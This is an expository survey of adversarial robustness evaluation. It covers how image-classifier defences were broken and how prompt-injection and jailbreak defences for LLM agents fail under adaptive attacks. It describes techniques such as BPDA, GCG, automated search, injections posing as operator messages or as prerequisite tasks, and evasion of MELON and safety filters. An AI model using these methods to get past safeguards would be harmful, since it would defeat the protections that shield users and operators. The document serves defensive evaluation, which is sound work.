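Suppose a designer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the classifier sees it. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so changing one to the other doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. The test then shows high robust accuracy. But an attacker who changes 108 to 116 moves the rounded value from 96 to 128, so adversarial examples may be as common as before even though PGD can no longer find them.

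Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced the term *obfuscated gradients* for this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found that defences cause it in three ways:

- Rounding, or arithmetic that breaks down numerically, leaves the gradient missing or wrong ("shattered").
- Randomness in the defence makes the gradient differ on every run, so a step that helps on one run may hurt on the next.
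- A long chain of computation, such as cleaning an image over and over, makes the gradient vanish or explode. If each of 50 stages halves it, less than a quadrillionth is left.

Against a blocked step, they proposed *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). A program computes a gradient in two passes, one forward from the image to the loss and one backward from the loss to the image. The attacker runs the real defence forward, but on the backward pass replaces the blocked step with a smooth function that behaves much like it. Many defences apply a cleaning step $g$ that is supposed to leave the image almost unchanged, so the attacker can simply pretend on the way back that $g$ does nothing:

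$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker cleans the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses it to change the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real cleaning step. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function for both the forward and backward passes, the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times less effective.

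Against randomness, the attacker averages. Let $F(x,r)$ be the loss on image $x$ when the defence makes the random choices $r$. Then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[F(x,r)]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x F(x,r_j).$$

The attacker makes $m$ fresh random draws, $r_1$ to $r_m$, at every step and averages the gradient over them, a technique called *expectation over transformation*. Tramèr and colleagues used it on ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. BPDA alone left one version with 35% robust accuracy, and averaging over 40 random deletions at every step cut that to 15%. ME-Net's original evaluation had instead restarted the whole attack several times, which helps little if the steps in every run go the wrong way.

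BPDA often works for a long chain of computation too. Alternatively, the attacker can avoid differentiating through the chain by searching only among images that the chain leaves unchanged.

An attacker can also work without access to the classifier's gradients. One method is to make small changes to the image and estimate the gradient from how the classifier's scores change. Another uses only the final label, starting from a misclassified image far from the original and moving towards the original while keeping the label wrong. A third is the transfer attack, but according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot refute a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

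### The re-evaluations of 2017, 2018 and 2020

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detectors designed to recognise and reject adversarial examples. They evaded all ten, mainly by adding a term for the detector to the attack's loss function, so that a single search could find images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The detectors had relied on traits of existing attacks that a new attack did not need to share. Almost no one at the time tested a defence with attacks designed for it, according to a later count by Tramèr and colleagues.

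A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The table gives some of the results.

| Defence | Robust accuracy its designers reported | Under the fitted attack |
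|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image, for example from pieces of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (replaces the image with a similar, more probable one) | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack that covers far more of the possible random patterns, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. However, the attacker doesn't have to try every pattern, because a sample of them at each step gives a good enough average.

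The second row of the table is the most worrying for a buyer, because adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the classifier weaker while appearing to make it much stronger. Adversarial training alone kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison. The designers had trained the combined defence against an attack that thermometer encoding hindered, and it had learned to resist only that attack. The two defences that withstood attack in 2018 were adversarial training, at 47% accuracy, and a variant of it whose designers had claimed only about 15%, with attackers allowed to change each image half as much.

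By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen of these defences from three leading conferences and, using only existing techniques, showed that every one was much less robust than claimed. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own.

One of the thirteen defences was a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores shift, on the assumption that adversarial examples are more fragile than ordinary images. Its designers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues saw that ordinary PGD produces examples on which the classifier is unusually confident, while attacks that seek the smallest possible change produce unusually fragile ones. Because the detector could detect both kinds, they took an ordinary image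 from another class and searched for an altered image whose scores matched that image's scores. When they averaged over the noise, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the examples.

### From reading the paper to a working attack

Another of the thirteen defences, *k-winners-take-all*, was designed to destroy gradients. Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next. In the defended network, a layer keeps only its largest numbers, the top 10% in the strongest version, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which numbers are kept, making the output jump. The designers reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the defence alone and 50.0% with adversarial training added.

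When they read the paper, Tramèr and colleagues looked for attacks that the designers had left out. The designers had run gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. Their gradient-free test used attacks transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest method of that kind. This was a weak test, because two networks that start training from different random values can differ greatly inside. No one had attacked the defended network by querying it directly.

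Tramèr and colleagues began with plain PGD at 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of climbing steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. To find out why, they plotted the classifier's scores along a straight line away from an image. The scores stayed flat, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient describes only the flat stretch where the image lies, not the jumps on either side.

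They reasoned that a jagged slope still rises in some direction over a wide enough stretch. So at each step, they estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random changes, each about as large as the attacker's whole limit. Over 100 steps, this took about two million runs of the network per image, which is far too many for an attacker who pays per query but feasible for one who has the weights. Robust accuracy was then 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% for the version with adversarial training. A network of the same design with only adversarial training keeps over 40%, so adding k-winners-take-all had cancelled nearly all the benefit of the training.

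### AutoAttack

Part of the work in these cases had little to do with any particular defence. Someone had to choose a step size, run enough steps and try a second kind of search. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated that part in 2020 with AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks that leaves the tester no settings to choose:

- *APGD-CE* is PGD with the usual loss (cross-entropy). It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
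- *APGD-DLR* runs the same search with a loss built from ratios of the classifier's scores. If a designer multiplies all the scores by 100, the usual gradient can vanish, but the ratios stay the same.
- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the tester then checks whether that change is within the limit.
- *Square Attack* uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the classifier closer to an error.

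An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under these attacks, and the results are comparable only if everyone runs all four. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that leaves out FAB as too weak to matter and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard.

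AutoAttack adapts its search to the classifier's outputs, but it runs the same four attacks against every defence. Three of them need gradients, so a single rounding step can disable all three. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't need gradients, but it struggles if the defence is also random because it can't tell real improvements from random variation. None of the four includes evading a detector in its objective.

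*RobustBench* avoids some of these problems by excluding classifiers that are random, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Its maintainers also invite outsiders to submit attacks fitted to particular defences, especially where AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated a defence's robustness. They worry that designers will otherwise adapt their defences to AutoAttack. A defence that AutoAttack breaks needs no further testing, but if the defence survives, its designer still has to work out why AutoAttack might have failed and build an attack that avoids the problem.

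### Signs that the attack is failing

A broken attack usually produces results that would be impossible if the search were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, and Tramèr and colleagues add others, such as results that keep changing with more steps. In this invented example, a designer wants to report the figure in the first row.

| Attack on the same classifier | Limit per colour value | Robust accuracy |
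|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | 64% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 51% |
| One gradient step | 8/255 | 58% |
| Best of 100,000 random changes | 8/255 | 62% |
| Queries only, no gradients | 8/255 | 29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 16/255 | 64% |
| PGD, 20 steps | none | 35% |

Going from 20 to 200 steps lowers accuracy by 13 points, so the original attack stopped too early. One large step does better than twenty small ones, which suggests that the longer search gets stuck. Random changes find errors that PGD missed, although a directed search should do much better than a random one. The query-only attack lowers accuracy much further than PGD, despite having less information about the model. Doubling the limit on the size of the changes makes no difference, although it gives the attacker more options. The last row is the clearest sign that the attack is faulty, because accuracy must fall to 0%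 when the changes have no limit. The designer can claim at most 29% accuracy under attack, and should repair the attack before claiming even that.

Each of these signs has turned up in practice. A defence based on error-correcting codes reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every colour value by half its range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can then get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. The defence's designers had taken their curve of accuracy against the size of the change as evidence that they were not masking gradients. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, removed a numerically unstable step, and cut accuracy at the usual limit on changes from 57% to below 5%.

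They also tested an ensemble, a group of networks that vote, whose designers had run PGD for only 10 steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Three repeats from different starting points lowered it to 7%, so running the designers' own attack properly had already removed most of the reported accuracy. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining images lowered it to 0%.

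Passing all these checks is still weak evidence. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the published evaluation of the noise-based detector that they later defeated completely. The planted examples of Zimmermann and colleagues are a further check.

A tester eventually has to stop looking for stronger attacks. One of the thirteen defences used adversarially trained detectors, and the best attacks lowered the robust accuracy of its two versions from 30% to 11% and from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues thought these figures were close to the truth. The defence was simple and had no obvious way of blocking gradients. Their attack was also simple, and doubling its steps and adding ten restarts improved it by only one more percentage point. These are good reasons to stop, but they don't prove that no stronger attack exists.

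### How robust classifiers are now

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 98 classifiers that *RobustBench* listed for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the newest from 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53%, and the best reached 75%, with 94% on unaltered images. Adversarial training had kept 47% in the 2018 re-evaluation, so robustness has improved, but slowly. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the average was 47% at half the limit. The robust accuracies in *VanillaBench* come from AutoAttack, and an attack fitted to each defence could lower them.

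Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared each robust classifier on CIFAR-10 with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Papers on defences rarely report this gap, so a reader who sees 84% accuracy on unaltered images can't tell how much the defence lowered it.

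### Letting AI agents write the attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no one could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this claim with language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent received a defence's code and had to produce adversarial images. It counted as breaking the defence if robust accuracy fell below half of ordinary accuracy.

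General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in the order a human expert would: run the defended classifier, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, and extend that to PGD. On the published code, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences respectively. The 20 failures at the first stage occurred mostly because the agent could not untangle the code that prepares the image. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, since the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, the agent never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues had thought this part of the work needed an expert.

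An updated version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), published that July, reports higher figures. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, while several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the course exercises. Some of the implementations were simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one doesn't always refute the original paper. The first version put the cost at less than $4 per defence, so a designer has little excuse not to run such an agent before publishing.

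These figures probably understate what agents can do by late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invent attack algorithms without human help. The agents received more than 30 existing methods, a fixed computing budget and a program that scored each new attempt, then repeatedly proposed, tested and revised attacks. Against one OpenAI safety model, *Claudini* reports success on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for the earlier methods. The agents did much worse without the library of earlier methods, so they were mostly building on known ideas. The targets were language models, so this is indirect evidence about image defences. Still, it is hard to maintain that adaptive attacks always need a human expert, or that inventing new knobs cannot be automated, as Tsingenopoulos and colleagues thought in 2023.

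### Why the method is harder to carry over

Defences for image classifiers are unusually easy to evaluate, yet researchers still made these mistakes for years. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that the field has now moved on to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warns that another decade could pass without meaningful progress.

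For an image, a program can check whether the change is within the limit and whether the label is wrong. For a language model, someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and researchers often use a second language model as the judge, which makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. If a defence contains a filter similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. The attacker may usually submit any text at all, so there is no standard limit like 8/255 for comparing two defences. Text is also made of separate words, which can't change by a small amount, so following a gradient works much less well than on pixels. Companies update their models without notice, and then no one can repeat the test.

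Rando and colleagues also point out that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated search does, whereas automated search found the stronger attacks on image classifiers. The results in *Claudini* suggest that this gap may be closing, but better search doesn't settle what counts as harm. The image problem was also clearer and easier partly because researchers had defined it narrowly, leaving out most of what a real attacker could do. Rando and colleagues accept that resisting small changes was only ever a necessary condition for robustness.

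## Attacking the safeguards of language models and agents

Researchers first tried to attack language models with the gradient methods that had worked on images. The best-known result is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that looks for a short string of tokens that makes the model comply when an attacker adds it to a forbidden request. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $e_w$ that of a possible replacement $w$. The gradient predicts that the swap will change the attacker's loss $L$ by about

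$$\Delta L\approx(e_w-e_i)^\top\nabla_{e_i}L.$$

This prediction is often wrong because a token, unlike a pixel, can't change by a small amount, so GCG has to try hundreds of promising swaps to find one that helps. Nasr and colleagues count 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to improve a string of 20 tokens. Agents add another obstacle, as He and colleagues point out, because they call tools such as a mail program between stretches of text, and no gradient passes through a tool call.

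Many evaluators relied on fixed lists of known attacks. A list takes little effort to run and produces comparable results, but it goes out of date as new models learn to resist the attacks on it. Nasr and colleagues found this problem in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents do office, travel and banking tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. The benchmark's static attack never succeeded against an agent running GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added, but an automated search for attacks succeeded in 75% of test cases. Even a defence that did nothing could therefore have scored a perfect 0% on the static test.

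### One loop and four ways to run it

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the results of attacking twelve defences much harder than the designers had. They describe all their attacks as one loop that proposes candidates, scores them against the defended system, selects the best, and updates whatever produces the next candidates. They ran this loop in four ways.

- *Gradients.* They used GCG, but only against one defence.
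- *Reinforcement learning.* A language model without safety training reads the methods section of the defence's paper and writes an attack. It sees the reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After 32 such sessions on a test case, training adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it produces more attempts like the ones that scored well.
- *Search.* The attacking model's weights stay fixed and a pool of candidates evolves instead. In each round, the model receives some earlier attempts with feedback and writes eight new ones, up to 800 queries per test case.
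- *People.* More than 500 contestants competed online for $20,000 in prizes. They typed in an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised.

A second language model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, which gives the search some direction after a failure. The program also keeps the best candidate for each combination of length and diversity, so one early success can't displace every other idea.

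The contestants did not know whether a defence was present. Their attacks were therefore iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive, whereas the reinforcement-learning attacks were both.

### The twelve defences

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Two, Spotlighting (which adds delimiters) and Prompt Sandwiching (which repeats the user's request), appeared earlier in the comparison of static and adaptive attacks. The third, RPO, optimises a protective prompt against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning got past RPO in 98% of test cases, and GCG did so in 96%. The same kinds of attack worked with these defences as without them. A common one presents the attacker's task as a step the agent must complete before it can do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this attack, because the planted task looks like part of the request.

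Three other defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on attacks that their designers had collected or generated. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded in every test case against the first two. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but attacks found by the search succeeded 96% of the time. Many of the successful attacks on these three defences imitated messages from the system's operator.

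The third group consists of filters, separate models that inspect text before or after the main model handles it. Nasr and colleagues gave the search each filter's confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Many successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of harmless mail.

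The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text probably contains instructions. The reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them. It eventually redefined the assigned task rather than openly replacing it, and the redirected model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. MELON runs the agent twice and compares the two runs.

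The table shows one defence from each group on AgentDojo, with success counted per test case. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The other rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Kind | Static attack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% (its designers reported 2%) | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
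| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% |

Spotlighting barely helped Gemini even against the static attack. Nasr and colleagues also report a 1% attack success rate with Spotlighting, but they measured it on MetaSecAlign, which had held the static attack to 5% without Spotlighting. The low rate is therefore mostly due to MetaSecAlign's training rather than Spotlighting's delimiters.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their numbers to rank all twelve defences, because they followed each paper's own benchmark where they could and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They aimed to show that the original evaluations were too weak, and the results do show this. *AutoPI* (2026) cites separate tests that support this conclusion, in which attackers with full access to the model succeeded more than half the time against each of eight agent defences.

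### What knowledge of the defence adds

The results for MELON show how much an adaptive attack's success depends on knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise whatever the tools returned. Summarising an ordinary document does not require sending an email or transferring money, so if both runs make the same tool call, MELON flags the document. To evade detection, an injection must take effect in the first run but not the second.

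A search with no information about this mechanism still succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, because some of its many attempts happened to have the right property. Nasr and colleagues then gave the search the defence's paper and code. It soon produced injections with different instructions for the two runs, and success rose to 95%. Repeated attempts alone had been enough in most cases, and knowledge of the defence removed about four-fifths of the remaining failures. Secrecy would presumably help more if a defence's weakness were harder to hit by chance, but only for as long as the design stayed secret.

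### Static and adaptive tests of agents

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a similar gap in January 2025. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Working with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's three other environments, which they were not designed for.

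CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times on five injected tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script. With repeated attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked readily. The average also gives a harmless email the same weight as a malicious script. CAISI recommends looking at the tasks separately, and a developer would need the separate figures to decide which permissions to give an agent.

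A larger comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, appeared in June 2026. It tests seven existing defences and proposes a new one, RETA, which trains an agent to check each planned action against the user's request. For each existing defence on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the paper compares the highest success rate of any static attack with the highest of any of six adaptive attacks. Averaged over the seven defences, these rates were 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-4B.

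| Defence | Highest static result | Highest adaptive result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

PIGuard and Prompt Sandwiching rank in the opposite order under adaptive attacks than under static ones, much as defences A and B do in the invented example at the start. PIGuard does far better in the static results, so a buyer who relied on them would choose it and get a defence that adaptive attacks beat almost twice as often as they beat Prompt Sandwiching.

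However, the averages overstate the effect of adaptation. The static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers picked because the undefended model was vulnerable on them. The undefended model's figure rose by 11 points, although it had no defence for an attacker to adapt to. PIGuard's rise of 44 points is much too large for the choice of cases to explain.

Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded in only 25% of cases here, compared with 96% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The two tests used different attacks, and different underlying models trained by the same method. The strongest attack succeeded in 57.5% of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B, even though the cases were chosen for vulnerability, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 100% against undefended Llama 3.3 70B. Either the attack on Qwen3-4B was weaker, or the model was so small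 that it often followed the planted instructions but failed to complete the task. In both cases, the defence would get credit for failures it didn't cause, so a test report should always include the undefended result.

### People and programs as attackers

Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge in their competition, although in a few the share of successful submissions rounds to 0.0%. They could compare the contestants with the automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

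The contest favours people because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of up to about 500 contestants succeeded, while the search got a single run. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking each scenario, three runs would break about 97% of them. Real runs would probably do worse, since the hard scenarios are likely to stay hard. Only a few contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and two others did worse than the search. In late 2025 the search was already about as good as a strong individual contestant, though not as good as all the contestants combined.

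Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences in a contest like this. In one task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% succeeded against the same model protected by PromptGuard. A filter that can only block text should not make an agent easier to hijack, so the difference almost certainly comes from who attacked each target and how. Contestants also earned more points for shorter attacks, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of it.

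Programs have since outperformed people on at least some tasks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that an attacking model trained at OpenAI found more working injections than people had on the same contest scenarios, though they add that people may still find kinds of attack that the model would miss. According to *Agent Against Agent* (2026), major AI companies increasingly rely on automated attacks.

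Human testing is also expensive. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that shows text to the model as an image. Seven expert red teamers worked a total of 144 hours for the study, at a cost of about $20,000. Of their 2,894 attempts, 386 succeeded against at least one model, or about $52 per successful attack. The researchers also counted the cases in which either the experts or the programs succeeded.

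*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed past exercises and found that people and agents need different instructions. People can use their own judgement to turn a description of the situation into an attack plan, but they can work only with simple interfaces. Agents can attack through any interface but need detailed instructions about method. The search by Nasr and colleagues fits this description. It tried many encodings, languages and disguises, but they noticed no completely new strategy. *AutoPI* argues that tests should also report how varied the successful attacks are. A program can reach a high success rate by using one trick on every case, and a designer who then blocks that trick has learned little about other attacks.

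### Judges that an attack can fool

All of these numbers depend on a judge, and an automated attack will exploit an automated judge's mistakes as readily as the defence's. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, where the attacker had to make the model print a certain phrase and scored higher the more likely the model was to produce it. The attacker found that repeating a string many times makes a language model likely to echo it, and so earned high scores that did not show whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the contest, a program normally checked what the agent had done, but they needed human judges to settle appeals.

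Repeated attempts make small errors much worse. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in a hundred as harmful, and a search makes 100 independent attempts on each test case. Even if the defence is perfect, the chance of at least one false success on a given case is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

A judge that is 99% accurate on harmless replies may be good enough for a static list but useless for a search. A judge can also miss successful attacks, which makes a defence look better than it is. Human checks of the reported successes would catch the false ones but not the missed ones, so a tester should also read a sample of the reported failures.

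An agent's reply may be the wrong thing to judge. *GreyZone* (2026) points out that an agent can appear to comply without performing the action, and that an action can have effects the reply doesn't mention. For example, an agent might write that it has forwarded a file when the mail program rejected the command, or it might forward the file and write only a summary of the user's day.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people attacked agents running 13 models from leading developers. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked the agent's tool calls for the harmful action, and a language model rated the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. The researchers based the reply's passing mark of 7 on experience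 with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one. A different mark would have given somewhat different totals of successful attacks.

The choice of denominator mattered more. Contestants made 271,588 attempts but asked for a verdict on only 67,634, usually after seeing what the agent did. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those judged. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure, which counts every unjudged attempt as a failure.

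### Agents that look safe because they stop working

A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the agent stop whenever it reads something suspicious. To show how much this reduces the agent's usefulness, evaluators report two further measures. *Utility on clean tasks* (often "benign utility") is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent still completes what the user asked.

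The June 2026 comparison contains a good example of why both are necessary. It shows PromptGuard protecting Qwen3-4B against one family of static attacks:

| | No defence | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Utility on clean tasks | 61.9% | 63.9% |
| Utility under attack | 46.0% | 19.5% |

The agent completed fewer than half as many of the users' tasks under attack as it had without the filter (third row), although the filter looks perfect in the first two rows. This is probably because blocking a suspicious document also removes the information the user wanted from it. Someone who only wants to disrupt a company's work could exploit this by planting text that triggers the filter.

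High utility under attack isn't proof of safety either, since an agent can finish the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Users would most like to know how often the agent does their task and ignores the attacker's. Let $U$ be the utility under attack, $S$ the attack success rate and $G$ this share of good outcomes. A report that gives only $U$ and $S$ still limits $G$:

$$\max(0,\,U-S)\;\le\;G\;\le\;\min(U,\,1-S).$$

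The lower limit applies if the user's task succeeded in every run that the attacker hijacked. In the example, $G$ is between 20.8% and 46.0% without the filter and exactly 19.5% with it. By this measure, PromptGuard made the agent worse against these attacks. It could still be worth using where a hijacked agent would do far more damage than an idle one.

Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also reduced performance on tasks that contained no attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a defence, about the same with either of two prompting defences, 58% with MELON, and 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector. Protect AI's detector sometimes wrongly flagged the secret that the attacker was trying to steal as an attack and removed it, which stopped the theft by accident. The researchers left those cases out of its success rate.

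Training a model to resist injections can, like a strict filter, make it less useful. He et al. trained Llama 3.1 8B on injections from an automated attacker, and one training method reduced its utility on clean tasks from 40% to 15%. The agents that stayed safe when reading suspicious emails could often no longer do much with ordinary ones.

### What held up

The PIGuard filter did best of the defences that Nasr and colleagues added to Gemini, but attacks still succeeded in 71% of cases and the agent lost almost half its usefulness. They doubt it would protect even this well if tuned to block fewer harmless documents. But they recommend filters as one layer of protection, since filters are easy to install and stop some careless attackers.

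Layers of defence help most if an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a small test in which 20 inputs built to evade one filter all got past it, but a combination of filters caught every one. However, nobody had designed those inputs to beat the combination, and Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks also got past combined filters.

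The choice of model often made more difference than the defence. With no defence, the search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini and 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding Spotlighting's delimiters lowered the success rate to 47% for GPT-5 Mini but barely changed it for Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel runs would also succeed against GPT-5 Mini most of the time, so its lower rates may not hold.

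Models also differed widely in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Contestants broke all 13 models, but only 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seventeenfold difference matters to someone choosing a model, even though contestants could choose where to spend their effort. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. This pattern supports the ranking because it does not depend on how many people attacked each model.

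A success rate of 0.5% is still too high if attackers can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 138 tries. The number of successful attacks on each model also rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Unlike most outside attackers, however, they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable these agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

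Two newer training methods have done much better than the ones Nasr and colleagues broke. RETA held the success rate of all six adaptive attacks to 7.5% or less on both of its models, with utility on clean tasks close to that of the undefended agents. He and colleagues report success rates of 0% to 10% for iterative-adaptive attacks on agents they trained with PIPETTE. These are the most encouraging results so far for defences that leave the agent's basic design unchanged. But they come from the defences' own designers and from tests on small models. RETA's 7.5% is three successes in 40 cases, and with so few cases the true rate for the same attack could be as high as about 20%.

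Nasr and colleagues did not attack agents that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted material, because an injection can't change the plan and so would have failed by design in most of their scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of tasks, since many ordinary requests, such as dealing with whatever is in the inbox, require the agent to read before deciding what to do.

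## Testing privacy defences with membership inference

Privacy attacks search a model's ordinary outputs for traces of its training data, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injections make the model misbehave. Membership inference is the simplest privacy attack, and testers can score its guesses without a judge because they know which records they trained the model on.

In a membership inference test, the tester trains a model and tosses a coin. On heads, the attacker receives a random record from the training data, and on tails, a new record from the same source. The attacker may query the model and then has to guess whether the record was in the training data. A good privacy defence keeps these guesses close to chance without making the model much less accurate.

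### Why average accuracy misleads

The simplest method, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), uses the model's loss on the record. If a classifier gives probability $p$ to the correct label, the loss is $-\log p$, which is small when the classifier is confident and right. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold.

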